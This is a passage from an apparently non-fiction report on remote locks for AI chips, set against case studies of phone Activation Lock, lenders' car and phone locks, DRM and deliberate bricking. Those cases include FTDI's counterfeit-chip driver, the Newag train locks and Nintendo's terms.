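Engineers can reduce the danger, but none of the usual defenses removes it entirely. The most obvious defense is to keep the signing key on an offline machine in a guarded room. An intruder in the control server then can't copy the key or sign anything with it, but can still put false requests in the queue. The people in the guarded room may sign those requests without realizing they are false.

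This works well for disabling orders, which the authority would seldom need to sign, but less well for licenses, which it has to sign constantly. Under Petrie's firmware design, staff could sign a month's licenses in one batch and load them onto the server. An intruder who stole the batch would gain little, because each license is for one chip and lasts for a limited time.

Under Petrie's later hardware design, staff couldn't sign licenses in advance, because each license has to match a chip's latest random number. The signing key would have to be available whenever a chip needed a license, so this defense against evasion makes the key easier for attackers to reach.

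As a compromise, the authority could keep a master key offline and use it to approve a working key for the server. If somebody stole the working key, the authority would approve a new one and tell chips to reject the old one. Honest owners would pass that instruction on to their chips, but smugglers wouldn't, and a chip without a reliable clock couldn't tell that the old key was out of date. Replacing the key would therefore stop attackers from sabotaging honest owners' chips, but smugglers might still use the stolen key to evade the rules.

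A leak of the master key would be worse. The dealership in Austin could change its passwords, but the manufacturer wires the public key into each of Petrie's security blocks, where nobody can replace it. Different kinds of block could trust different keys, so that a thief would need several. Alternatively, the authority could split one key among several institutions. Either measure would make theft harder but would also give a saboteur more places to interrupt the supply of licenses.

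### Rate limits and delays

A limit on the number of disabling orders would restrain both insiders and intruders. If the dealership's system had allowed five lockouts a day, disabling 100 cars would have taken 20 days, and the staff would probably have noticed much sooner. An attacker who controls the control server could change a limit set there, so the offline signing machine should enforce it. Even then, a thief who has copied the key could sign orders elsewhere and avoid the limit.

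Rate limits would also slow a legitimate emergency shutdown. At 500 orders a day, it would take about five and a half years to stop a million chips. An authority that wanted to halt AI training quickly would need a way to bypass its own limit, and attackers would then focus on that bypass. Rate limits don't help against a saboteur who blocks license renewals, since this doesn't require sending any orders. Chips are protected from that attack only by the time left on their current licenses.

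A delay would give people a chance to cancel a false order. The chip could receive an order on Monday and stop on Thursday, with a notice to its owner in between. Most of the Viasat modems that failed did so within about 45 minutes, while staff were busy with the first phase of the attack, so a three-day delay could have made a great difference. But the cancellation has to reach the chip, and an attacker who still controlled the network could block it. Requiring a second signed message to confirm the order would be safer, because the chip would keep running if none arrived. However, a smuggler could then save the chip by disconnecting it from the network, even after the first message had arrived. A three-day delay would also be far too long in an emergency.

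### Separate keys for separate fleets

The attack on Viasat affected only one part of its network, and an authority could limit the damage from a stolen key by dividing AI chips into groups with separate keys. Suppose a million chips trust a single key, and thieves have a 1 percent chance of stealing it in a given year. If the authority instead used 20 keys for 50,000 chips each, and each key independently had the same 1 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft that year would rise to about 18 percent, but each theft would compromise 50,000 chips instead of a million.

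On average, key theft would still expose 10,000 chips a year. The authority would accept more small disasters to avoid a total one. That is usually a good trade-off against saboteurs, but it may be a bad one against smugglers, who would need only one of the 20 keys if they could choose which chips to buy. The calculation also assumes that the thefts are independent. If all 20 keys were in the same vault, or one employee could use them all, dividing the fleet would achieve very little.

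Varying the chips themselves has a similar effect. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making parts of the security circuits reconfigurable, so that chips could have many different designs and an attacker who defeated one design could reach only a fraction of the chips. They also note that the longer a chip stays in service, the more time attackers have to find a way in. But a manufacturer would have to test and maintain every design, which might leave it less time to fix any one of them.

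### What outside auditors could find

These measures help little if the manufacturer has built in a backdoor or if the officials who run the system abuse it. Outside auditors could inspect the chip's design, watch the factory and check how staff create and store the keys. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also calls for active oversight after the design is finished, including tracking chips before and after production.

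Auditors can't take every chip apart, so they would have to examine a sample. If somebody had tampered with 1 percent of a million chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one tampered chip. If somebody had tampered with only 100 chips, the chance would be about 3 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching the large-scale cheating that a treaty would have to prevent than a small number of chips altered for one customer. In both cases, the auditors would also have to recognize the tampering.

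Audits also go out of date, because any later firmware update can introduce a new flaw. Auditors would have to examine each release before the chips accepted it, which could delay urgent repairs. They would also need access to the chip's design and to the rooms where the keys are kept, which would make them insiders too.

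## Locks on stolen phones and unpaid cars

Phones and cars have had remote locks for more than a decade. Anti-theft locks on phones serve the owner, who decides whether to use them, while locks on cars and phones bought on credit serve the lender, who can use them against the person who depends on the device.

### How Activation Lock works

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 to make stolen iPhones hard to resell. Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) to the British Parliament explains that the lock comes on automatically when the owner turns on Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, and ties the phone to the owner's Apple account. Anyone who then wants to turn off Find My, erase the phone or set it up again needs that account's password. Apple says the password is still needed even after the owner has erased the phone remotely.

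The check happens during phone setup. Gary Davis, a senior director at Apple, told British MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the phone contacts Apple's servers, which check its IMEI (the serial number of its modem) and look for signs of fraud before the phone can be activated. The lock is fail-closed at setup, because an erased phone is useless until Apple's servers approve it. But a phone that its owner is already using doesn't need repeated approval, so a server failure at Apple wouldn't stop it.

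Activation Lock doesn't help much when a thief has watched the owner type their passcode. In 2024 Apple added an optional setting called Stolen Device Protection. When the phone is away from its usual places, anyone changing the account password must scan their face or fingerprint, wait an hour and scan again. The delay gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost. Over 90 percent of British iPhone users have Find My on, and over 55 percent of eligible British devices have Stolen Device Protection on.

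Default settings matter because a thief usually can't tell whether a phone is locked before stealing it. Suppose a working phone sells for £350 and a locked one for £50 as parts. If 20 percent of phones are locked, a stolen phone is worth £290 on average. If 90 percent are locked, it is worth £80, so even owners who never turned on the lock are safer.

### What Minnesota and California required

In May 2014 Minnesota became the first American state to pass a phone kill-switch law. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Smart Phone Antitheft Protection*, any new smartphone made from July 2015 onward and sold in the state had to come with an antitheft function or be able to download one, free of charge. The law didn't specify what the function had to do, who could trigger it or who could turn it off. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported a journalist's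 complaint that the law didn't require a kill switch.

The second half of Minnesota's law was stricter and dealt with buyers of stolen phones. It required used-phone dealers to record each seller's identity, photograph the seller's face, and pay by mailed check or electronic transfer. Dealers couldn't buy from anyone under 18.

California's law, *Section 22761* of the Business and Professions Code (2017), comes much closer to a set of rules for a kill switch. It also covers phones made from July 2015. The lock must be able to stop an unauthorized person from making calls, sending texts or using the internet. It must survive a factory reset, and it must be reversible so that an owner who recovers the phone can use it again. The law allows, but doesn't require, 911 calls and emergency alerts to keep working on a locked phone.

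The phone must offer the lock during setup, but an "authorized user" can decline it or turn it off at any time. Only that user, or someone they have chosen, may do so. A separate California law generally requires a court order before a government agency can use the lock to cut off somebody's service. A shop that knowingly sells a phone without the lock risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

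The law doesn't define "authorized user". It's clear who that is when one person buys a phone, uses it and keeps the receipt, but less clear when a couple share an account or separate. Apple and the British police later argued about a similar problem.

### Whether the locks reduced theft

Officials soon announced large falls in theft. MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014) reported that by June 2014 iPhone robberies had fallen by 38 percent in San Francisco, 24 percent in London and 19 percent in New York. AppleInsider's *Apple's Activation Lock drives iPhone thefts down 40% in San Francisco* reported larger falls for the first full year: 40 percent in San Francisco, 25 percent in New York, and 50 percent in London for thefts of all smartphones.

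These figures don't measure the effect of the state laws, which applied only to phones made from July 2015 onward. Apple had introduced the lock voluntarily, though under pressure from prosecutors and mayors. The officials in New York, San Francisco and London had campaigned for kill switches, as WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) notes, so they had a reason to publicize good results.

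Results elsewhere were mixed. 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities* cites police data collected by the Wall Street Journal, in which iPhone thefts fell by 11 percent in Oakland and 17 percent in Austin but rose by 32 percent in Seattle. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, suggested that thieves were still willing to steal iPhones because older ones weren't locked by default and locked ones could be sold for parts.

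None of these figures comes from a study with a proper comparison group. The closest is a rough comparison in *Homeless in Vancouver*, a Georgia Straight column that cites PC World. In the first five months of 2014, iPhone thefts in New York fell by 19 percent, while theft in general fell by 10 percent. If iPhone thefts would otherwise have followed the general trend, the lock accounts for about nine of those 19 percentage points. Over the same months, thefts of Android phones rose in all three cities. This suggests that the lock deterred thieves, but that some of them switched to other phones.

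Even that comparison is weak, because some phones attract thieves far more than others. Civil Service Quarterly's *Stop thief how data can help prevent mobile phone theft* (2014) made this point when it argued for a public index of each handset's theft risk. If more people in New York were carrying Samsung phones in 2014, thefts of Samsung phones would probably have risen regardless of what Apple did.

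### Why London's thieves still wanted iPhones

The lock did not end the trade in stolen phones. Victims reported about 64,000 smartphones stolen in London in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024. About 80 percent of them were Apple devices. Buyers paid thieves £300 to £400 for a phone that cost £1,000 or more new.

Most of the phones went abroad. British networks block a phone once its IMEI is on a shared list of stolen phones, but the police told the committee that the organization running the list covers only about 10 percent of the world's network operators. Coverage is poor in North Africa and much of Asia, and Algeria and China were the most common destinations.

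Of the 4,177 stolen iPhones covered in the Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, 70 percent had Activation Lock on and 84 percent later connected to Apple's network. Even if every phone without the lock connected, about 2,250 phones with it must have connected too, more than three-quarters of those locked.

The connections suggest a widespread failure of the lock, but they don't prove that anybody could use the phones, because an erased phone has to contact Apple's servers before Apple can refuse to activate it. The police said they were still working with Apple to understand the data. The street price suggests that many of the phones did work, although Apple says a phone's parts can sometimes be worth more than the whole phone.

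Some locks have failed. 9to5Mac reported in June 2026 that criminals had been using illicit software to get around Apple's protections and reset stolen iPhones, which could then be sold abroad as new. Apple has since blocked the software, using data from the police.

### The argument over a second lock

From October 2023, the Metropolitan Police asked Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone reported stolen. This block would work even in countries whose networks ignored the shared list. It would also change who could trigger a lock, because it would depend on somebody's report that a phone was stolen, whereas Activation Lock depends on the owner's password.

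Apple objected that the person reporting a phone stolen might not be its owner. Davis told MPs in June 2025 that more than 1,000 people a month impersonate Apple's customers to obtain their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. Someone who could get a stranger's phone blocked could demand money to have it restored, and an abusive partner could have a victim's phone blocked. Google's witness, Simon Wingrove, said that Google could already block a phone through its owner's account, and that the list of stolen IMEIs belonged to the phone networks. Using the list for another purpose would need agreement across the industry.

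The police asked Vodafone whether people abused the blocking that British networks already did, and Vodafone said it saw no significant abuse. The networks could also unblock a phone they had blocked by mistake. Vodafone's answer is useful evidence because British networks have blocked phones on a large scale for years. But a false report to a network cuts off the owner's mobile service, while a block by Apple or Google could also cut off the services that make the phone useful, so criminals might be more tempted to abuse it.

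Kit Malthouse, an MP and former policing minister, suggested that Apple and Google profited from replacing stolen phones, which Davis denied. In October 2025 the committee complained to the Home Secretary that the companies weren't doing enough, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. The head of the Metropolitan Police, Sir Mark Rowley, then gave the industry until June 1, 2026 to make meaningful commitments. Parallel Parliament's *Home Office written questions* (2026) shows that the government was still waiting for them at the end of March.

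In June the police and Apple announced an agreement to share the identifiers of stolen phones. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, Apple had also changed its security worldwide to make stolen phones harder to reuse. Rowley said that thieves had not managed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in recent weeks. The police still want the government to prepare a law setting minimum technical standards, in case the companies lose interest.

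London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). It recorded 39,793 from January to August 2026, 19 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The "four-year low" in the title slightly overstates the fall, because it refers to the lowest August since 2022, and August 2026 still had about 20 percent more offences than August 2022.

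Apple should not get most of the credit for the fall, which began before its change and was very uneven. Between January and May 2026, London had 6,700 fewer phone thefts than a year earlier. Westminster, where the police had concentrated their efforts, accounted for 4,500 of that drop. Phone theft fell by about 46 percent there and by only about 10 percent in the rest of the city. A worldwide security change should reduce the value of a stolen phone everywhere, so the pattern is more consistent with improved policing than with improved locks.

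The police have also noticed that thieves now pose as a trusted organization and ask victims for the password to unlock the stolen phone, and that some use threats. A stronger lock makes the person who can open it a more attractive target, as with a signing key.

### Locked phones that nobody stole

Honest owners can also be locked out of their phones. Apple warns on an archived support page that people who can't recover their account may be unable to reactivate their device. The usual remedy is to send Apple a support request with proof of purchase, as MacDailyNews' *How to remove Activation Lock on an Apple device* (2024) explains. This is difficult for someone who was given the phone or paid cash for it.

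Second-hand buyers have a similar problem if the seller forgot to remove the lock. Apple once had a web page where anyone could check whether a phone was locked by entering its IMEI, but took it down. According to iDownloadBlog's *Activation Lock*, the only reliable check now is to have the phone in hand, which is little help to someone buying online.

Recyclers can't tell a stolen phone from one whose owner forgot to sign out before donating it, and they can't unlock either one. Apple doesn't accept locked phones for trade-in or repair. Since October 2024 the lock has also covered parts, so some parts from a locked phone work in another iPhone but with reduced features. The lock makes stolen phones less valuable to thieves and honestly donated phones less valuable to recyclers.

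Two British phone companies, Virgin Media O2 and VodafoneThree, have begun permanently disabling new phones stolen from their shops, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). This case is simpler because the company that sends the order owns the phone, and nobody has stored photographs on it or come to depend on it. The main danger is that a stock-keeping error permanently disables a phone somebody has paid for.

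### Cars that won't start

Lenders use starter-interrupt devices, such as the black boxes in Austin, to keep a car from starting when the borrower misses a payment. Some models block the starter when they receive a remote command, like a chip that can be disabled remotely. Others require a new code after each payment and block the starter when the code expires, like a chip that needs its license renewed. Many also beep as the due date approaches.

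The devices are most common in loans to people with poor credit. In 2014 the New York Times reported that lenders had put them in about two million American cars. One borrower in Las Vegas, three days behind on a payment, couldn't start the car to take a feverish child to the hospital. Another told Nevada legislators that their car had shut down on a freeway. Makers say the devices only prevent a car from starting and can't stop one that is moving. But a driver who turns off the engine at a remote gas station at night may still be stranded.

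In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices consumer lending, sued the loan company USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and wrongly sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times. The agency said some of the borrowers were not in default and others had been in touch with the company about their payments. As in Austin, the devices worked correctly. The mistakes came from the lender's records and decisions, so a better device wouldn't have prevented them.

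The bureau relied on a general ban on unfair practices because no federal law deals specifically with starter interrupts. Several states have their own rules. California's apply to "buy here, pay here" dealers, who sell cars and make the loans themselves. The dealer must disclose the device to the buyer in writing at the time of sale, and must give a warning days before using it and another at least 48 hours before. After disabling the car, the dealer must still let the buyer start it for at least 24 hours in an emergency.

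The emergency rule lets a borrower with a sick child drive to a hospital without first persuading somebody at a call center. It does the dealer very little harm, since a borrower who misuses it gets one more day of driving.

### Phones bought in installments

Lenders can lock phones in much the same way. Dion Price, chief executive of the British company Trustonic, told the Commons committee that it does this for more than 70 phone networks, shops and lenders in 35 countries. He gave the example of a customer who pays $100 and leaves the shop with a $1,000 phone. The lender needs a way to make sure it gets the other $900, and sending someone to collect the phone might cost more than the phone is worth.

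Trustonic uses locks that manufacturers have already built, such as Samsung's Knox Guard and Google's Device Lock Controller. It receives each phone's IMEI before the sale and enrolls the phone when somebody first turns it on. Price says it can then lock or unlock the phone within 30 seconds anywhere in the world, if the phone has a mobile or wireless signal. Price was describing the company's own product, but customers pay for it, which suggests that it works reasonably well.

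Price proposed that Britain enroll every imported phone in a national system, run by a regulator or another central body, which would protect owners unless they opted out. This would help people who never look at their settings. It would also create one system able to lock most of the phones in the country, with the same dangers that Nvidia describes for kill switches in chips.

The Reserve Bank of India told lenders in 2024 to stop locking borrowers' phones. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Reserve Bank was planning to allow the practice again, provided that borrowers agreed in advance and lenders could not access their personal data. Supporters hoped that lenders would then offer more small loans to people with poor credit. Critics replied that many Indians need a phone to work, bank and receive public benefits, so locking it could take away the income they needed to repay.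 The next month, the Reserve Bank said it was still weighing the arguments.

Requiring consent protects borrowers less than it protects iPhone owners, who can refuse Activation Lock and keep the phone. A borrower who refuses the lender's lock probably won't get the loan.

### Do locks make people repay?

The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Uganda by the economists Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram. They worked with a company that sold home solar systems on credit and could switch them off remotely. The company offered its customers loans for school fees. For some borrowers, but not others, it would switch off the solar system if they didn't repay.

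Adding a lock to the loan cut the default rate by 19 percentage points. The lock could have made people more willing to repay, or people who didn't expect to repay could have turned the loan down. To separate the two effects, the economists included a third group, who accepted a loan with the lock and then learned that it wouldn't apply to them. Comparing this group with people who accepted the ordinary loan showed the effect of who borrowed, and comparing it with people who faced the lock showed the effect of the threat. About two-thirds of the drop in defaults came from the threat.

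The loans also raised school enrollment, so the borrowers' families gained as well as the lender. A company that loses less to default can afford to lend to more people, though it might keep the extra profit instead.

The result probably carries over to phones better than to cars. A family whose solar system is shut off loses its lights but can usually still earn money, while a borrower who can't drive to work may lose the job that was paying for the car. Lenders would therefore do better with a lock that inconveniences borrowers than with one that keeps them from earning money. Blocking games and videos on a phone while still allowing calls might be enough.

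### Where an AI chip would fit

Phone and car locks use similar technology, but mistakes harm different people. An iPhone owner who locks the wrong phone suffers the consequences, and so has a strong reason to be careful and to fix the mistake quickly. When a lender locks the wrong car, the driver may miss work, while the lender loses little.

| | Activation Lock | Lender's lock on a phone | Starter interrupt in a car |
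|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | The owner, through their account | The lender or its contractor | The lender |
| Can the user refuse it? | Yes, at any time | Usually only by giving up the loan | Usually only by giving up the loan |
| Notice before locking | Not needed, since the owner asks for it | Depends on the country and the contract | California requires several days |
| Use in an emergency | California lets the lock leave 911 calls working | Depends on the country and the contract | California requires 24 hours of driving |
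| Undoing a mistake | Password, or proof of purchase | Within 30 seconds, once the lender agrees | A command or code, once the lender agrees |

An AI chip with a license lock would be more like a financed car than a stolen phone. A regulator or manufacturer would control the lock, and the buyer could refuse it only by not buying the chip. If the chips stopped by mistake, the owner would have to persuade the regulator or manufacturer to unlock them, and neither would be losing money while the chips were off.

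Some of the car rules would transfer easily to chips. Warning the owner before a license lapses would give a smuggler almost no advantage, because the chip will stop whether or not the smuggler disconnects it. Allowing an emergency day of use after the license lapses would also carry little risk, because in 24 hours 10,000 H100s could do only about 3.5 percent of the computation that brings a model under the EU's stricter rules. The chip would have to refuse a second emergency day until it received a valid license, or the owner could use one every day.

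Mistakes would be harder to undo quickly on chips than on phones. Trustonic can unlock a phone in 30 seconds, but only after its customer decides to unlock it. A borrower can prove payment with a bank statement, while the owner of a chip that failed a location check would have to prove where the chip is.

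## Digital rights management and locks that serve the manufacturer

A lender usually removes its lock once the borrower has repaid the loan, but digital rights management (DRM) lets the seller control what a product can do even after the buyer has paid in full. Film studios, game companies and printer makers have sold products this way for decades, so there is a long record of how well these locks work and what sellers end up using them for.

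### How the seller stays in control

A DRM system for films scrambles each film with a secret key. The seller sells the scrambled copy to anyone but hides the key inside approved players, which unscramble the film only if it meets certain rules, such as coming on a disc from the right region. The buyer therefore owns both the scrambled film and a player containing the key, so the system depends on the buyer not finding the key.

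An online check lets the seller keep control of the key after the sale. The device identifies itself to the seller's server, which sends back a key or a license that may expire. The seller can refuse the next request or stop running the server. In 2014 Nest, Google's sister company, bought Revolv, which made a hub for controlling lights, locks and thermostats. Nest shut down the service in May 2016, and the hubs stopped working, though Nest offered refunds. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) quotes an owner whose security lights would no longer react to motion.

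Forced updates let the seller change the rules after the sale. Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with an option to install the Linux operating system, then removed the option in a 2010 update, citing security. Owners who refused the update could no longer play online. Sony settled a class action over this for $3.75 million in 2018. Contracts usually allow such changes. Nest told customers in its license that if they didn't want automatic updates, "your remedy is to stop using the Product".

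An AI chip that runs on expiring licenses would work much the same way, except that a film player has to contain the secret key, while a chip can check its licenses with a public key.

### How long the locks lasted

DVDs went on sale in 1996, and by late 1999 anyone could download a program that unscrambled them. The stronger system on high-definition discs lasted less than a year before people began copying films. Nintendo released its Switch console in March 2017, and thirteen months later researchers published a flaw in the permanent startup code of its main chip, made by Nvidia. No update could repair that code, so Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles.

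The PlayStation 3's security lasted about four years. It failed because Sony repeatedly used the same random number in its signatures. Each signature combined Sony's secret signing key with this number, which should have been different every time.

In a simplified version, the signature times the random number equals the message plus 3 times the key, and everybody knows the 3. Suppose Sony signs message 4 with signature 5, and message 9 with signature 6. An outsider then has two equations:

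5 × random number = 4 + 3 × key

6 × random number = 9 + 3 × key

Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that the random number is 5. The first equation then becomes 25 = 4 + 3 × key, so the key is 7. If Sony had chosen a new random number for the second message, the two equations would have had three unknowns. Real signatures use much larger numbers and remainders, but the same algebra works. Once hackers had the key, they could sign software that the console accepted as Sony's.

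Locks on popular products have typically lasted between a few months and a few years, and Nvidia's mining limit fits this pattern. Locks on AI chips may last longer, because chips can't be copied as easily as films. One person who unlocks a film can share copies with everyone else, but each H100 would need its own attack unless the flaw was in software or, as with Sony, in the key.

Copying also explains why paying customers bear most of the inconvenience. A pirated film has no lock, but people who bought the film have a locked version and lose access to it when a server closes or a player breaks.

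### A law that protects the lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal in the United States to bypass a technical measure, such as a digital lock, that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to make or sell tools for doing so. A person can violate the ban on bypassing without copying anything. Since software is copyrighted and almost every modern machine contains some, manufacturers soon tried to use the law to protect locks that had little to do with copying.

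Lexmark sued a company whose chips let other firms' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued a company that sold a compatible remote control. Both manufacturers lost on appeal in 2004. In Chamberlain's case, the court held that bypassing a lock is illegal only if it has some connection to copyright infringement. Another appeals court rejected that condition in 2010, so whether a bypass is legal may depend on where in the country the case is heard.

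European law has a similar rule in the 2001 copyright directive, and a narrower one for computer programs. In 2014, in a case that Nintendo brought against an Italian seller of console accessories, the EU's highest court held that the law protects only proportionate measures against unauthorized copying and similar acts. In the 2021 Top System case, it ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into something a programmer can read) to correct errors, even if this means disabling one of its functions.

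A license check in an AI chip's firmware would probably qualify for protection under section 1201. An American company that bypassed it could face a lawsuit from the manufacturer as well as penalties from the regulator. The law would do little to deter a smuggler in China. It could still discourage outsiders from looking for flaws in the lock, although the United States has an exemption for good-faith security research.

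### Orwell on the Kindle

In July 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from its customers' Kindle e-readers after the rights holder complained. The company that had put these editions in Amazon's store did not own the American rights. Amazon also removed the books from sale and refunded the customers who had bought them.

The customers had done nothing wrong, and some lost more than a book. A 17-year-old in Michigan had been taking notes on *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for a school assignment. The notes survived, but the passages they referred to were gone.

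Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologized and called the decision "stupid". Amazon offered to restore the books and notes or pay $30. The student sued, and in the settlement Amazon paid $150,000 to the lawyers. It also promised not to delete books from American customers' Kindles again unless the customer agreed or got a refund they had asked for, the book contained harmful code, or a court or regulator ordered the deletion.

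The rights holder had a fair complaint, but Amazon could have resolved it by ending sales and paying damages. Deleting the books was attractive because it was easy. The settlement restricted how Amazon could use its power to delete books but did not remove that power.

### The counterfeit chips that FTDI switched off

FTDI, a Scottish company, makes a chip that connects older electronics to a computer's USB port. Both the chip and its counterfeits are popular with hobbyists and small manufacturers, and some counterfeits carry FTDI's logo and part number. FTDI also writes the Windows driver that the chip needs. The counterfeits used that driver too, so FTDI was in effect providing free software for its imitators.

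In August 2014 FTDI released a driver that disabled counterfeit copies of its USB chips. A USB device carries a product number that tells the computer which driver to load. SparkFun's *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips* explains that the new driver silently changed this number to zero in the fake chip's permanent memory. No computer, on any operating system, would then recognize the chip. A skilled owner could restore the number, but any Windows machine with the new driver would set it back to zero.

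The driver distinguished genuine chips from fakes by a small difference in how they handled instructions to rewrite their memory. An independent programmer reverse-engineered the driver and found that it left genuine chips unchanged. On fakes, it also adjusted a second value so that the memory's built-in error check would still pass. Hackaday (2014) called this clear evidence that FTDI had acted deliberately.

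Windows Update installed the driver automatically. Consumerist's *Windows Update Breaking Counterfeit Computer Chips* (2014) pointed out that someone who bought an adapter had no way to know where its chip came from, and that the adapter's maker might not know either. SparkFun, an electronics retailer that sold about 30 products with the chip, was confident about the boards it assembled itself but had to test those it bought ready-made.

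FTDI's license warned that using the driver with a fake chip might "irretrievably damage" the chip. The warning was in files that Windows Update never displayed, so Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, called it "less than useless". The group argued that a company whose rights have been infringed should go to court, and that owning a trademark does not give it the right to break other people's property.

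Within days, FTDI withdrew the driver from Windows Update. Its chief executive, Fred Dart, promised a new version that would reject fakes without directly affecting the user's hardware, according to The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014). Hackaday (2016) reported that FTDI's latest driver inserted the words "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!" into the data coming from a fake chip. This left the chip intact, but a machine expecting a temperature reading or a motor command might behave oddly when it received those words instead.

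The counterfeiters had already been paid, so they lost nothing on the chips that FTDI disabled. FTDI may have lost some honest customers. Several engineers commented on Hackaday's articles that they would stop designing products with FTDI's chips, because even a careful buyer couldn't be sure of getting real ones. Angry comments are weak evidence of lost sales, but the engineers' reasoning is sound.

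This case is uncomfortable for supporters of chip locks because FTDI seems to have identified fake chips accurately and still punished the wrong people. A location check on AI chips could lead to the same mistake if a smuggler had sold the chips on to an innocent buyer, such as a hospital or university that bought second-hand servers.

### The Polish trains

In 2021 Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in southwestern Poland, needed major servicing for 11 Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag. Newag bid for the work, but a rival workshop, SPS, won it. After SPS serviced the first trains, they wouldn't start. More than half of the trains were soon out of service. The railway had to change its timetable, and SPS faced daily penalties, RAILTARGET reports.

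SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security experts, to examine the trains' control computers. They concluded that somebody had deliberately written locks into the software. Woźniak describes several in *Newag admits*. Some trains would lock after standing still for more than 21 days, as a train in a workshop might. Others would lock if their satellite position fell within areas that included the sites of independent workshops. One train, operated elsewhere, locked itself from November 21 to December 1 and again from December 21 to January 1. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the group's findings trustworthy.

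Dragon Sector unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings instead of the software, because altered software would have needed a new safety certificate. They didn't fix the train that locked by date, since the dates were part of its software.

Newag denies in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is Polish rail safe?") that it ever installed anything to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It says it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without the necessary software license, and accuses the hackers of endangering passengers.

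The safety argument deserves some weight, because nobody should casually alter the control system of a passenger train, and Dragon Sector's own caution suggests they agreed. The argument about motive is less persuasive, since Newag had bid for this contract and lost.

Newag has also changed its account of where the locks came from. In April 2024 its spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function, and passed on a theory that the hackers' changes had made the trains "go crazy". But in its lawsuit, Newag accepts that the hackers installed no modified software. The trains had also stopped before SPS hired the hackers. These facts don't prove who wrote the code, but they make it very hard to blame Dragon Sector.

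Newag is suing SPS and the hackers for almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million, alleging that they infringed its copyright by copying and decompiling the software. Under the Top System ruling, a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors. Newag argues that the hackers only changed a setting, so they corrected no error and had no need to decompile anything. Woźniak compares this to claiming that a mechanic who tightened one screw didn't need to know how the engine worked. Newag also argues that neither the railway nor SPS was a lawful buyer, because neither ever had a license for the software.

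The trial opened in Warsaw on August 28, 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. Krechetov and Savenkova reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and damages, and that prosecutors and the Polish competition authority had taken up the case. According to Newag, the competition authority had declined to open proceedings in 2022 because it considered the matter a private dispute about access to software. As of autumn 2024, no court had decided who put the locks in the trains. Newag also demanded that the repaired trains be taken out of service, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*.

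If Dragon Sector is right, the locks stayed secret for years because they looked like breakdowns. The staff in Austin also first thought their customers' cars had mechanical faults. An AI chip lock that records why it stopped the chip, in a form the owner can read, would at least save the owner from looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Nintendo's new terms

In May 2025, shortly before the Switch 2 went on sale, Nintendo changed its American user agreement. Under the new terms, customers may not "bypass, modify, decrypt, defeat, tamper with" the protections of its account services. If they do, Nintendo may make the device "permanently unusable in whole or in part". Fortune (2025) presents the change as part of Nintendo's long fight against piracy.

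The threat wasn't entirely new. In another console agreement, Nintendo warns that an unauthorized modification may leave the console permanently unusable after an update. A customer could read that as a warning about an accident, whereas the 2025 wording makes disabling the console a penalty Nintendo can choose to impose. In the British version, Nintendo says only that a digital product may become unusable, according to Dataconomy (2025).

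Nintendo has banned consoles from its online services, but it doesn't appear to have made a whole console permanently useless under these terms. Wilson (2025) criticizes the bans on behalf of the Free Software Foundation in *New Nintendo DRM bans consoles, makes users beg for forgiveness*. A banned console can still play some games, but it loses much of its value. Someone who buys a used console may find that it is banned because of what the previous owner did.

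The clause may help Nintendo even if the company never carries out the threat, since it could frighten some people away from pirated games. It also frightens people who want to run their own programs on a console they own, which the new rules forbid as well, according to TechRadar.

### Rules that a company makes and enforces itself

Tusikov calls this "regulation by bricking". She defines bricking as any deliberate interference with a product's software intended to make the product work less well, so the term covers Nest's shutdown of the Revolv server as well as permanent damage. The company writes the rules in a license that few customers read, watches for violations through the device's connection, and carries out the punishment itself, without needing a judge or legislator.

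Tusikov borrows a distinction between technology that encourages people to follow a rule and technology that forces them to. A driver can ignore a car that beeps until they fasten the seatbelt, but a customer can't get money from a cash machine that holds it until they take back their card. Bricking also forces compliance, and a customer who thinks the company has misread the rules can complain only after the device has stopped working.

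In one of the earliest cases, TiVo, which made digital video recorders, sued the satellite company EchoStar for patent infringement. In 2006 a Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable recorders already in its customers' homes. EchoStar appealed, and the companies later settled. The court process let EchoStar argue its case before any recorders stopped working, but its customers had no say.

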